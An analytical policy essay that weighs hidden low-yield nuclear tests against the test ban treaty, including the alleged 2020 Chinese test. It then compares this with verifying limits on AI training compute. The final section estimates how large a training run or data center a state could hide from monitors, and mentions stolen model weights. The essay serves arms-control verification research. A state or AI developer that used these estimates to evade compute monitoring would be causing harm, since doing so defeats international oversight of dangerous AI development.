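A Russian weapon could frighten Estonia even if it added nothing to Russia's ability to destroy American cities. Bailey and Scheber say that about 30 countries rely on American nuclear protection, including the NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Some allies told the Strategic Posture Commission that only very specific American nuclear weapons could meet their needs. Bailey and Scheber fear that allies who lost confidence in American protection would seek their own nuclear weapons, and that ratifying the treaty might therefore encourage proliferation.

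The National Research Council accepted that low-yield weapons could threaten allies, especially those on Russia's borders. But it said Russia would not need new tests to field them, and it found nothing about the threat that would require the United States to test. If the threat and the response are the same with or without a treaty, the threat is not a reason to reject the treaty.

Critics argue from history that small tests matter. Bailey and Scheber quote Don Linger, a former head of American underground testing at the Defense Nuclear Agency, on Soviet tests in Kazakhstan that Western monitors missed. Linger wrote that some of these tests were used to develop a new type of very low-yield weapon, which would by then have been in the Russian arsenal. If he is right, undetected tests have produced a usable weapon, but Russia already has it, which supports the committee's view that Russia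 has little need to cheat for one now. The critics' argument is stronger for China, which may have no such design.

Both sides warn that allies might build their own nuclear weapons, an indirect effect that does not follow from the physics of small tests. The National Academy of Sciences thought Japan and South Korea might do so if the NPT broke down, while Bailey and Scheber think allies might do so if the American arsenal fell behind.

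This objection narrows the technical claim. The 2002 committee mainly assessed threats to the United States, and "little added threat" is harder to defend for a country within range of battlefield weapons. The policy inference still holds if the allies are no worse off with a ban than without one, which seems likely for those near Russia and less certain for those near China.

### Small gains over many tests

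Critics also argue that judging each test separately misses what a program of tests can achieve. Bailey and Scheber list benefits that grow with repetition, such as trained designers, working test facilities and better-checked computer models. The usual reply is that every additional test is another chance to get caught, though a cheating country can partly offset that risk by making each test smaller.

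A better reply is that some gains do not accumulate. Repeating a 300-ton test twenty times gives no better evidence than doing it once that a first stage will reach its full yield. Siegfried Hecker, then director of the Los Alamos laboratory, told the Senate that most designs could be adequately tested between 1 and 10 kt. Bailey and Scheber use his answer to show the value of low-yield tests, but it agrees fairly well with the committees' view that new strategic weapons would require tests of several kilotons. The critics and the committees mainly disagree about whether a state could hide tests of that size.

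A state that tested secretly for ten years would accumulate skills and computer models, which could give it a head start if the ban collapsed or it left the treaty. The damage would then depend on how quickly other states could catch up. American policy was to be ready to test within 24 months, and the Strategic Posture Commission urged Congress to fund that readiness, but Bailey and Scheber report that the government allocated only about $5 million to it in 2010.

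Most of the technical claim therefore holds even if a state conducts a long series of small tests, at least for boosted and thermonuclear weapons. Such a series is a problem for the policy inference, however, because the committee's worst case assumed that the treaty would last. A fuller comparison would include a ban that fails after years of secret preparation, but that danger also exists without a ban, when states can prepare openly.

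### Authority and enforcement

Lugar's main complaint was about verification and enforcement rather than what a 100-ton test could achieve. International Information Programs reported that he called the treaty's verification regime ineffective and its enforcement process "practically nonexistent". He also said "I do not believe it can succeed" of the treaty's goal of banning all nuclear explosions, in a statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute. The Heritage Foundation's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and U.S. Nuclear Disarmament* objected that enforcement would ultimately rest with the United Nations Security Council, where Russia and China can veto any action.

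Bailey and Scheber also cite the precedent of Iraq, which obstructed United Nations inspectors for years after the 1991 war with little consequence, even though the inspectors had sweeping powers to check that it had given up its weapons of mass destruction. They expect governments to hesitate before demanding a test-ban inspection, because inspectors who found nothing would seem to clear the suspect.

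Defenders of the treaty can reply that tests below the monitoring limit are still banned. The National Academy of Sciences wrote that hidden tests were "not to be condoned" even where they would do little harm. An undetected test also does little to weaken a treaty's authority, because nobody knows that the treaty has failed. Its authority weakens when governments detect or strongly suspect a violation and do nothing.

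That reply fully defends the technical claim but leaves a gap in the policy inference. The committee's conclusion that little of the benefit would be lost applies only to tests that stay hidden. Years of public accusations that nobody can prove could damage trust in the treaty even if the alleged tests had no military value. More sensitive instruments could make this worse by detecting more events that analysts cannot explain.

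Even a weakly enforced treaty has some value compared with no treaty. Once in force, it gives its members a right to request inspections and a legal basis for complaint. But American ratification alone would not bring the treaty into force. The Strategic Posture Commission recommended that, if the Senate agreed to ratify, the five recognized nuclear powers should apply the verification measures, including on-site inspections, among themselves without waiting for the treaty to enter into force.

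### The moratorium as the real alternative

After voting against the treaty in 1999, its Senate opponents said that the United States should continue its moratorium on testing, according to International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999). The 2002 committee did not treat a moratorium without a treaty as a separate case, although that is roughly what followed. Bailey and Scheber observe that the dire predictions of 1999 did not come true.

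The most damaging objection to the worst-case comparison is that nuclear powers may hold back from testing even without a binding treaty. That outcome is much closer to a strictly kept ban than to open testing. On the invented scale used earlier, having no treaty might then be worth 90 points instead of 20, and the treaty would add 10 points instead of 80.

But states can also cheat on a moratorium. If hidden tests lower both scores by 4 points, the moratorium falls to 86 and the treaty to 96, so the treaty is still 10 points better. The possibility of cheating is therefore little help in choosing between the two.

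The moratorium also means that the United States would give up less by ratifying. Supporters on the Strategic Posture Commission pointed out that the country was not testing anyway, so ratification would not affect its current or planned work on the arsenal. Ratification would chiefly make a return to testing slower and harder. Supporters see this as a benefit, since other countries would be bound too, and a president can end a moratorium by announcement, as the order of October 2025 suggests. Bailey and Scheber consider it a danger, because the United States might need to test quickly to deal with a new threat.

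The Commission's opponents of ratification denied any link between American testing and the spread of nuclear weapons. South Africa gave up its weapons while the United States was still testing, and India, Pakistan and North Korea went ahead with theirs after it had stopped. These cases show that American restraint does not dissuade a determined government. They are weaker evidence about whether renewed American testing would encourage a hesitant government, which is the effect the 2002 committee feared.

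None of this concerns what a small test can achieve, so the technical claim is unaffected. The second conclusion of 2002, that the worst case without a treaty is worse than the worst case with one, also remains true, but it is a weaker argument for ratification when the most likely alternative is a moratorium.

### How the 2009 commission split

The treaty was the only subject on which the 12 members of the Strategic Posture Commission could not agree, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CTBT Back in the Spotlight*. The commission's chairman, William Perry, supported ratification, and its vice chairman, James Schlesinger, opposed it. Both were former defense secretaries. The commissioners printed the arguments for and against ratification one after the other.

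Both supporters and opponents of the test ban used the 2002 report selectively. Supporters quoted its sentence comparing the worst cases but did not mention that the committee expected most states to stay in the NPT without a test ban. Opponents cited its finding on hidden tests as evidence that states could conceal explosions of up to 1 or 2 kt and use them to develop new weapons. They treated this upper limit as a practical capability, although the committee thought the real figure was probably much lower.

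The commissioners did agree that the administration should prepare a net assessment of the treaty's benefits, costs and risks, which neither National Academies committee had set out to provide. Bailey and Scheber present their study as a response to that call. Two members of the Commission say in its foreword that it expands the case against ratification, and Schlesinger was one of its reviewers, so it is better read as one side's argument than as a neutral assessment.

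Some of the disagreement was negotiable. Presidents had promised "safeguards" to accompany the treaty, such as funding for the weapons laboratories and a readiness to withdraw if an important weapon became unreliable. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* notes that senators can negotiate over safeguards but not over the treaty's advantages and disadvantages. Stronger safeguards could ease worries about American weapons and skills, but they would do little for an ally near China or for enforcement. The Commission also recommended that the United States regularly review, even before the treaty entered into force, whether staying within it still served American security.

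## Rechecking the judgement: the alleged Chinese test of 2020

The National Academies committees worked with the evidence they had in 2002 and 2012, so their judgement needs rechecking when the facts change. That may have happened in February 2026, when the United States accused China of secretly conducting a nuclear test on June 22, 2020, and of preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. Both committees had thought that a state might be able to hide some tests of that size.

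### The accusation and the public evidence

Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, made the accusation at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on February 6. He said that China had decoupled its explosions to hide them. His wording left it unclear whether China had already carried out a test of hundreds of tons or had only prepared for one. According to Liang, the United States had never before directly accused China of violating the test ban. In 2019 the State Department had expressed only "concerns" about activity at Lop Nur.

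The public evidence is mainly a weak seismic signal that a monitoring station in Kazakhstan recorded about 450 miles from Lop Nur. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, put its magnitude at 2.75. The Star Tribune reported that he later told the Geneva conference it was "not typical of mining explosions". The CTBTO said its network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart and that these data alone could not establish the cause.

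Analysts interpret the two events differently. Rombach, of the German research institute SWP, suggests that the second signal came from a cavity collapsing after a decoupled explosion. Schneider raises the possibility of two separate nuclear explosions, while Yeaw spoke of "a singular explosion". The CTBTO's approximate locations for the two events are about 60 kilometers apart. That is too far apart for a collapsing cavity unless the locations are very inaccurate, which they may be for such weak signals.

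NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, found that the P-waves were strong compared with the S-waves, as they usually are in an explosion. But it cautioned that an earthquake can look the same when only one good station has recorded it, and it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. At the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of Lop Nur's northern tunnel area from March 26 and June 25, 2020, and saw no significant change, though two images of one part of a large site are weak evidence either way.

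China called the accusation "completely groundless". Eleven days after DiNanno spoke, no other government had confirmed it, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), a note from the Polish research institute PISM. American officials may know more than they have published, since Schneider reports that Yeaw had examined information beyond the seismic signal. The National Research Council foresaw this difficulty in 2012, when it found that American intelligence could monitor tests better than the CTBTO could, but that the government might be unable to use what it learned in diplomacy.

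Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the test happened. They can still ask whether it would matter if it did.

### What yield the signal could represent

An analyst can convert the magnitude of 2.75 into a yield with the 2012 committee's formula for small explosions in hard rock. Where seismic waves travel well, the analyst subtracts 4.45 from the magnitude. This leaves −1.70, the base-10 logarithm of the yield in kilotons, so the yield is about 0.02 kt, or 20 tons. Where the waves travel poorly, subtracting 4.05 instead gives about 50 tons. If the explosion was decoupled, the analyst multiplies the yield by the committee's factor of 20 to 40 for hard rock.

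| Basis for the estimate | Fully coupled | Decoupled in hard rock |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 formula, waves travel poorly | 50 tons | 1–2 kt |
| 2012 formula, waves travel well | 20 tons | 0.4–0.8 kt |
| State Department's estimate | 10 tons | 0.2–0.4 kt |
| Formula fitted to past tests above 1 kt | 5 tons | 0.1–0.2 kt |

The 2012 formula gives 20 to 50 tons without decoupling and 0.4 to 2 kt with it. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, gave OPB similar estimates. Dando said that if the event was nuclear, its yield was perhaps tens of tons, or hundreds of tons to a kiloton if China had set it off in a large cavity. The State Department's lower figure falls between the two formulas' results.

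These numbers hold only if a single nuclear explosion produced the whole signal and 2.75 is measured on the same magnitude scale as the committee's formula. An error of 0.3 in the magnitude would double or halve the estimated yield, and an error that size is easy to make with so few recordings. No nuclear test has confirmed the decoupling factor for hard rock.

Rodgers and Bermudez describe Lop Nur as a salt lake suited to decoupling, but Liang reports that China tested there in granite and other rock. Using the decoupling factor of 70 measured in salt would raise the range to 1.4 to 3.5 kt.

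The committee put the detection threshold for Lop Nur at about 20 tons for a fully coupled explosion. A cautious cheat would have kept the signal down to that of about 8 tons. If China did test, and the State Department's figure of 10 tons is right, China was nearly that cautious. If the signal was that of 20 tons or more, China either accepted a high risk of detection or made a mistake, perhaps because the cavity muffled the explosion less than expected or the device yielded more.

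The same threshold suggests that only some tests of "hundreds of tons" could be hidden. If the apparent yield were reduced by a factor of 20 to 40, a 200-ton test would look like one of 5 to 10 tons and would probably escape detection. An 800-ton test would look like one of 20 to 40 tons, and monitors would probably detect it, though they might be unable to show that it was nuclear, as with the 2020 signal.

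### What China could have gained

The magnitude alone does not establish the military value of the alleged test, because the possible yields span three rows of the National Research Council's 2012 table. The listed uses range from safety tests at a few tons, to proof tests of compact weapons at a few hundred tons, to low-yield boosted and thermonuclear weapons above 1 kt.

China's purpose matters as much as the yield. Rodgers and Bermudez offer four possible explanations: a safety test, work on new designs, practice in recognizing other countries' decoupled tests, or an accident. A safety test would add little to the threat China poses, and practice in detection would add nothing. Rombach considers 200 to 400 tons unusually high for a safety test and thinks a test of warhead design more plausible. But an American safety test accidentally produced 500 tons in 1957, so a high yield doesn't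 rule out an innocent purpose.

Yeaw argued that countries do not take such risks "without an expectation of significant gain". His argument is reasonable evidence of motive but weak evidence of military effect. Chinese officials may have thought the risk was small. They may also have wanted something that matters more to China than to anyone else, such as reassurance about their own warheads.

Schneider argues that China could use a test of hundreds of tons to try out a new low-yield weapon at its full yield, or a large fraction of it, and could also develop weapons designed to destroy buried command posts. Schneider quotes a CNN report in which American officials said China was seeking low-yield weapons for use close to home, including in a war over Taiwan. The officials also believed that the test was part of an effort to fit several small warheads on one missile.

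The argument about low-yield weapons is strong. It agrees with the 2012 table, and China, unlike Russia, may have no tested low-yield design to adapt. The gain would matter most to Taiwan and to American forces and allies in the region.

Schneider's claim about missile warheads is harder to accept. It relies on JASON's finding about 500-ton tests, which concerned first stages that American scientists already understood well. To extend the finding to China, Schneider argues that China stole a great deal of American design information, a possibility that the 2012 table does not account for. If the new warheads are close to designs that China has already tested or copied, a few hidden tests might give it enough confidence to deploy them. For a new design unlike those, the committee expected China to need several multi-kiloton tests.

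Rombach agrees with Schneider that the tests could be valuable to China, but draws the opposite conclusion about what the United States should do.

### Why China's gain is a poor reason for American tests

China's short test record makes a hidden test more useful to China, and open testing would be even more useful. One more test would add about 2 percent to China's total of 45 and about 0.1 percent to the American total of 1,054. A count of tests is a crude measure of knowledge, but the difference is so large that better instruments or a well-chosen experiment would be unlikely to reverse it.

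If the United States resumed testing, China would have a reason to test openly, and could then test at the multi-kiloton yields that new strategic weapons require. Rombach therefore argues that the United States has the most to lose from a general return to testing. The experts Losey interviewed for Defense News (*Experts*, 2025) also agreed that other countries would test if the United States did, and would use the chance to catch up.

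Schneider defends American testing partly as reciprocity, arguing that decades of secret Russian and Chinese tests "more than justify" Trump's order. Rombach summarizes the arguments of other advocates, who say that American warheads contain aging plutonium and that the computer models for them still depend on Cold War data. Those would be reasons to test even if China had never cheated. Rombach replies that no unresolved problem with the weapons urgently requires an underground explosion. Since 1992 the United States has also conducted 34 experiments that compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction.

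In 2012, the National Research Council found that hidden tests were unlikely to require the United States to test again. This finding relied on the United States being able to match, without new tests, whatever a cheating country could develop through hidden ones. Schneider disputes part of this, saying that the United States has nothing like the weapon for buried targets that Russian officials have described. But the United States could respond to such a weapon without copying it, for example by better protecting its command posts or by threatening retaliation with the weapons it already has.

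So if the accusation is true, the alleged test could have technical significance for the balance in East Asia, and the 2012 finding could still be correct. A single test of a few hundred tons would not show that China can develop new strategic weapons in secret. A long series would be more worrying, especially if China then deployed small warheads unlike any it had tested before 1996. Evidence of hidden tests of several kilotons would be worse, because it would contradict the committees' estimates of what monitors can detect and what a country can gain by cheating.

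### How the United States has responded

Trump's order to test "on an equal basis" came on October 30, 2025, three months before DiNanno's accusation. Energy Secretary Chris Wright soon played down the announcement, according to Rombach. DiNanno later said that Trump had been referring to Russian and Chinese tests. What "equal" means is still unclear. Kimball (2026), in *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, writes that neither the White House nor the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American warheads, has explained which kind of test the order covers. Kimball heads the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the treaty.

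The committees had asked whether hidden tests would make American tests necessary, so the order contradicts their expectation less than it seems to. According to Kimball, the NNSA and the military command in charge of nuclear forces have reaffirmed that there is no technical or military reason to resume explosive testing. The case so far suggests that a president may want to test even when the weapons experts see no need, which the committees' technical judgement did not cover.

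Planning has nevertheless continued. Kimball cites an internal NNSA document from February 2026 that sets the end of 2028 as the deadline for carrying out the order. Rombach explains that under a Clinton-era directive, the agency could conduct a basic test with few instruments in 6 to 10 months. A fully instrumented test would take 24 to 36 months, and tests for a new weapon up to five years. A test with few instruments would teach American scientists little, so it would serve mainly as a political signal. In October 2026, a year after the order, the Arms Control Association was still describing a return to American testing as a threat.

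The government has also tried to improve detection. On September 30, 2026, the agency set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada and measured the results with seismometers and sensors for sound, electromagnetic signals and tracer gases. According to NNSA (2026), the experiment focused on detecting decoupled explosions of the kind the agency says China conducted, and the data will help check models and refine detection software.

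This response fits the reasoning of the two reports much better than a nuclear test would. It could reduce the yield a cheat can expect to hide, and it gives China no new reason to test. But chemical explosions can't fully settle how well a cavity in hard rock would muffle a nuclear explosion. Better detection can also change the interpretation of old data. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that similar American experiments between 2021 and 2023 may have helped officials reinterpret the signal of June 2020, which would explain why they now speak with more confidence.

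American officials said in September 2026 that they had also been quietly discussing China's growing arsenal and the alleged test with Chinese counterparts, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). CNN then reported that the two governments had considered visits to each other's nuclear sites. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) repeats CNN's account that China first raised the idea, but senior Chinese officials denied this to the Arms Control Association.

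### Political significance

The political effects of the accusation depend much less on yield. A 10-ton nuclear explosion would break the ban as clearly as a 1 kt one, although it might be far less useful. Even a false accusation can do damage if other governments believe it or use it as a reason to test. Rombach points out that the law behind the American moratorium allows the United States to resume testing if another state tests, so the accusation may give it a legal justification for doing so, whatever China learned.

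The timing of the American accusation has added to suspicion of it. The United States made it more than five years after the event, just after the expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026) notes that Washington was then calling for a broader arms control treaty. China said the United States was inventing an excuse to resume its own tests. None of this shows that the accusation is false, since a government can also choose a convenient moment to publish a true accusation.

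The wider danger is that one country's test could prompt others to test. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned in August 2026 that any resumption of testing would "risk triggering reciprocal tests and an arms race", the Associated Press reported. Many of the states that might follow, such as India and Pakistan, have far more to learn from open testing than the United States does. A hidden test of modest value could lead to large military changes if other governments respond with tests of their own.

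American officials have also begun to attack the treaty itself. The American mission advertised a UN event on October 8, 2026, by calling the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". At the event, Yeaw argued that the treaty's monitoring could not verify a ban on explosions of every size. That is true, but the argument applies the strictest standard of verification, which no network can meet. Yeaw's public evidence against China came from a station in the treaty's network, so the network can at least raise suspicions at very low yields.

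Monitoring at the test sites could help resolve those suspicions. In 2023 the head of the NNSA suggested that the United States, Russia and China might use radiation detectors to observe one another's permitted experiments. The Biden administration invited observers from the other recognized nuclear powers to the Nevada site, but Rombach reports that China and Russia declined. In May 2026 France, Britain and the United States proposed talks on better test monitoring. Kimball argued in a speech (published as *The CTBT at 30*, Arms Control Association, 2026) that such voluntary measures are needed because inspections are not available until the treaty enters into force. If China agreed to them, these measures would do more than extra seismic stations to distinguish a banned explosion from a permitted experiment.

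Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that, if Washington insists on testing, the major powers could instead openly permit and monitor very small tests, perhaps below 500 tons. This would reduce the incentive to cheat and be better than unrestrained testing. But JASON found that tests near that limit start to provide useful information about boosting, and China would probably learn more from them than the United States would. A 500-ton limit would also legalize most of the tests that the United States accuses China of preparing.

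## Measuring training runs and estimating how large a hidden one could be

A training run gives off no seismic signal, so almost everyone who wants to limit AI development has chosen training compute as the quantity inspectors could check instead.

### Why training compute stands in for yield

In a brief on verifying frontier AI, the United Nations (2025) called computing power one of the most promising things to check, partly because developers need it and will probably rely on it more as their systems become more capable. The largest runs also leave physical traces. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, says they use hundreds or thousands of specialized chips running together for weeks or months. (Chinchilla is a language model.) Few companies can supply such chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost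 all the advanced processors, and that only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose limiting training compute. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. They say they would prefer to limit dangerous abilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, whereas a developer can calculate compute in advance.

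Training compute is a weaker guide to danger than yield is. A 10 kt explosion releases the same energy whoever built the bomb, but two runs of 10^25 operations can produce models of very different ability if one developer has better data or algorithms. A developer can also improve a finished model with a small fraction of the compute that went into the original. Some systems reach better answers by computing for longer each time they are used, and training totals don't include that compute.

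A state may not need its own training run if it can steal a trained model. Shavit points out that someone can copy a model's weights, the internal numbers set by training, without being detected and then run the copy on consumer hardware. A stolen model is ready to use, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still has to build the bomb.

Measuring a training run's compute requires a rule for counting calculations, because chips can work with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and 8-bit calculations are less precise but about twice as fast. Under the MIRI draft, states would use whichever way of counting gives the higher total. Without such a rule, two honest inspectors could disagree by a factor of 2. American estimates of Soviet yields in the 1980s were also uncertain by a factor of 2, but seismologists needed better measurements to reduce that uncertainty, whereas better definitions can remove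 the disagreement about compute.

### Thresholds in law and in draft agreements

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, but may argue that the model is less capable than would be expected from that much computation. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, set the threshold at 10^26. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had used the same threshold for a reporting rule, when no known model had reached it.

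These laws rely mainly on companies to report their own training runs, so what an outside monitor could detect had little visible influence on the thresholds. Lawmakers wanted to single out the most capable models, using compute as a rough sign of capability, and to spare smaller developers. The bill that New York's legislature passed required a computing cost above $100 million as well as 10^26 operations, and California reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

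Draft international agreements vary much more. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals and found four that named a maximum training run:

- MIRI's draft would ban runs above 10^24 operations.
- Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) would ban them above 10^25.
- *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) would ban them above 10^27, and would require a license from 10^25.

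The highest of these caps is a thousand times the lowest. All four proposals aim to stop anyone from building systems that humans could not control, so each cap presumably reflects a judgment about where danger begins, and those judgments differ widely.

Scher and colleagues explain their numbers more fully than most treaty drafts do, although they call them guesses that need further study.

| Limit in the MIRI draft | What it would do | What set it |
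|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | Ban larger training runs | Danger, with a margin for better algorithms |
| 10^23 operations | Ban larger runs that modify existing models | Danger, and the impossibility of recalling published models |
| 10^22 operations | Require approval and monitoring above this level | Low danger below it, and the burden on hobbyists |
| 16 H100 chips | Require larger groups of chips to be in monitored sites | Danger, cost and the reach of monitors |

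The cap of 10^24 operations was already below the state of the art when they proposed it. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model they describe as near the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations.

The last row matters most for monitoring. The H100 is an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than almost any hobbyist would spend. The MIRI researchers calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. They say they chose 16 partly because smaller groups of chips would be increasingly hard to find.

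These limits mostly avoid the circular reasoning that can spoil a standard of military significance. The researchers based the cap of 10^24 on what they thought a model could do, and the chip limit depends largely on how long a small group of chips would take to reach that cap. They also say the chip limit might have to fall to 8, even though that would be harder to enforce, a change they would have no reason to consider if the limit depended only on what could be detected.

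The draft cites the 1974 limit of 150 kt on nuclear tests as a precedent for numerical caps. It also cites the 1963 test ban treaty's exemption for underground tests to support phasing in controls on smaller sites.

### Proposals that already leave small runs alone

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check one another's compliance with rules on "large-scale" AI, defined as the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months. It excludes smaller uses partly because large-scale development carries particular risks. Checking smaller uses would also mean intruding on modest computer clusters and even consumer devices, and would need more precise methods, because small violations can be hard to distinguish from measurement error.

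Only the first of these reasons concerns significance. The others show that monitoring small runs would be costly or unreliable, which could be true even if small runs were very dangerous. Baker and colleagues recognize this gap and say it is unclear whether a frontier model has to be deployed at large scale to be dangerous.

Shavit's proposed monitoring system has a similar limit. It covers specialized data-center chips, and he acknowledges that unmonitored older chips and consumer hardware set an "implicit lower bound" on the size of the runs it could verifiably detect. He argues that runs producing new capabilities, which society most needs time to adapt to, are more likely to require large numbers of chips that governments can monitor. But he adds that smaller models can also do substantial harm, such as by providing computer vision for terrorists' drones. He still would not extend the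 system to personal computers, because he considers such surveillance unethical.

The MIRI draft comes closest to the National Academies' argument. It says that training on 16 H100s for a realistic length of time "probably poses minimal risk", provided that governments also restrict research into better algorithms. This is a falsifiable claim about what a cheat could gain.

Baker and colleagues chose "thousands of chips" for their definition so that it would follow the frontier over time, a feature the nuclear debate lacks. They suggest that monitors might start at hundreds of thousands, because leading developers were already approaching that scale in early 2025. A threshold that rises with the frontier is easier to enforce, but a run large enough to need checking one year could be exempt a few years later, even though the model it produced would be no less capable. That is acceptable if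 danger comes mainly from being ahead of everyone else, but if danger begins at a fixed level of capability, the threshold should stay where it is or fall. Which is right depends on what a run of a given size can produce.

### From chips to operations

To turn a number of chips into a training run, an analyst multiplies four things:

operations = chips × operations per second × share of that speed achieved × seconds

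Chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second achieve less than that in practice, because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. If 1,000 of these chips average 40 percent of their top speed over a 100-day run, or 8.64 million seconds, they perform about 3.5 × 10^24 operations (1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million). Ten thousand chips would perform about 3.5 × 10^25.

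The figure of 10^15 rounds the speed of the H100, which performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Researchers use the H100 as a unit, so a newer chip that is twice as fast counts as two "H100-equivalents". Power can also be estimated per H100. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that a site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, or 1.2 kilowatts per chip.

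Data centers were installing faster chips in 2025 and 2026. The smuggling cases listed in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that one Nvidia B200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s. Each B200 draws roughly 1.8 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, according to Nvidia's specifications. At the same 40 percent utilization, 1,000 B200s would complete about 8.6 × 10^24 operations in 100 days, and 10,000 would complete about 8.6 × 10^25.

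One can also start from a legal limit and calculate how large a site a cheat would need to reach it in 100 days.

| Training run | H100s needed | Power | B200s needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.35 MW | 120 | 0.2 MW |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 3.5 MW | 1,200 | 2 MW |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 35 MW | 12,000 | 21 MW |
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 350 MW | 120,000 | 210 MW |

Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking of AI data centers lists Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, at an estimated 946 megawatts. A site that could reach 10^26 operations in 100 days with B200s would draw about 2 percent of that power. If Colossus 2 held only B200s and used them all for one run, it could complete about 4.5 × 10^27 operations in 100 days.

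The table shows a mismatch between two of the proposals. On the lowest reading of "thousands of chips for several months", say 2,000 H100s for two months, the methods that Baker and colleagues describe are designed for runs of at least about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the MIRI cap. A state could therefore break the MIRI agreement with a run that those methods were not designed to catch.

Newer chips also do more computation with the same electricity. A 10-megawatt site full of H100s could complete about 2.9 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, and one full of B200s about 4.8 × 10^25. Scher and Thiergart estimate that efficiency improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year over the long run, which would multiply the operations such a site could complete tenfold in five years. A seismic threshold in kilotons stays the same unless the network changes, but even if monitors can always find every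 site above 10 megawatts, the largest training run they could miss grows every year unless the agreement keeps newer chips out of hidden sites.

An estimate of the largest training run that could be hidden needs a duration as well as a number of chips. A nuclear test is over in an instant, but a training run can last months, so a cheat can make up for having few chips by running them for longer. Ten thousand H100s would pass 10^26 operations in about 290 days. A longer run also gives others more time to notice it. If the chance of discovery is 10 percent in every 100 days, and each period is independent, the chance of discovery within a year is about 32 percent.

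### How much computing a state could keep out of sight

Published estimates vary widely, partly because they address different questions. The most detailed is by Koopmanschap and Barten, who divide monitoring into watching chips at declared sites, tracking new chips as factories make them, and finding undeclared chips. They expect the last task to fail first as smaller training runs come to matter. Declared chips are easier to check because inspectors know where they are, and new chips are easier to track because they come from few factories.

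Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if nobody tries to hide a site, others can usually find it if it has at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts. Most of this detection relies on satellites, since large data centers have distinctive cooling equipment. Smaller sites look like ordinary commercial buildings, and there are far more of them to rule out, a problem seismologists also face at low magnitudes. An earlier study they cite estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

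Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can fully rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they say a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. The MIRI researchers are somewhat more optimistic about detection. They think intelligence services could probably locate data centers of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search could become quite difficult below 100. Scher and Thiergart, by contrast, judge that a state that already had the chips could probably hide each cluster of 5,000. That estimate is per cluster, so it does not limit the total a state could hide.

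Another way to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be is to count the chips that can't be traced. Of about 20.2 million AI chips in the world, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million but would still have something like a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. Chips are also harder to locate than to trace to an owner. Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers covered facilities with only 15 percent of the world's chips, although Epoch AI had not tried to find smaller data centers.

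Smuggling offers a partial check on the supply estimate. Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. The middle estimate was 660,000, roughly a third of China's AI computing. So chips can cross a border in large numbers without appearing in official records. But smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden after they arrive, because buyers can put them in ordinary commercial data centers and selling them within China is not illegal. The estimate is therefore evidence that a large state could acquire enough chips for a secret project, but it is of little use in judging whether the state could run them unnoticed.

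The highest specific figure for a secret project comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of how the United States and China might delay superintelligence until 2040. One branch includes a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the 200 million that the scenario forecasts worldwide at the start of 2029. The figure is an assumption made for the story, and the AI Futures Project thought that others would very likely detect a project of that size.

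| Computing out of sight (H100-equivalents) | Basis | Run in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Scher and Thiergart: a state could probably hide each such cluster | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 10,000 | Koopmanschap and Barten: mostly findable if nobody hides it | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 100,000 | Koopmanschap and Barten: difficult to hide, but not ruled out | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| 500,000 | AI Futures Project: assumption in a scenario for 2029 | 1.7 × 10^27 |
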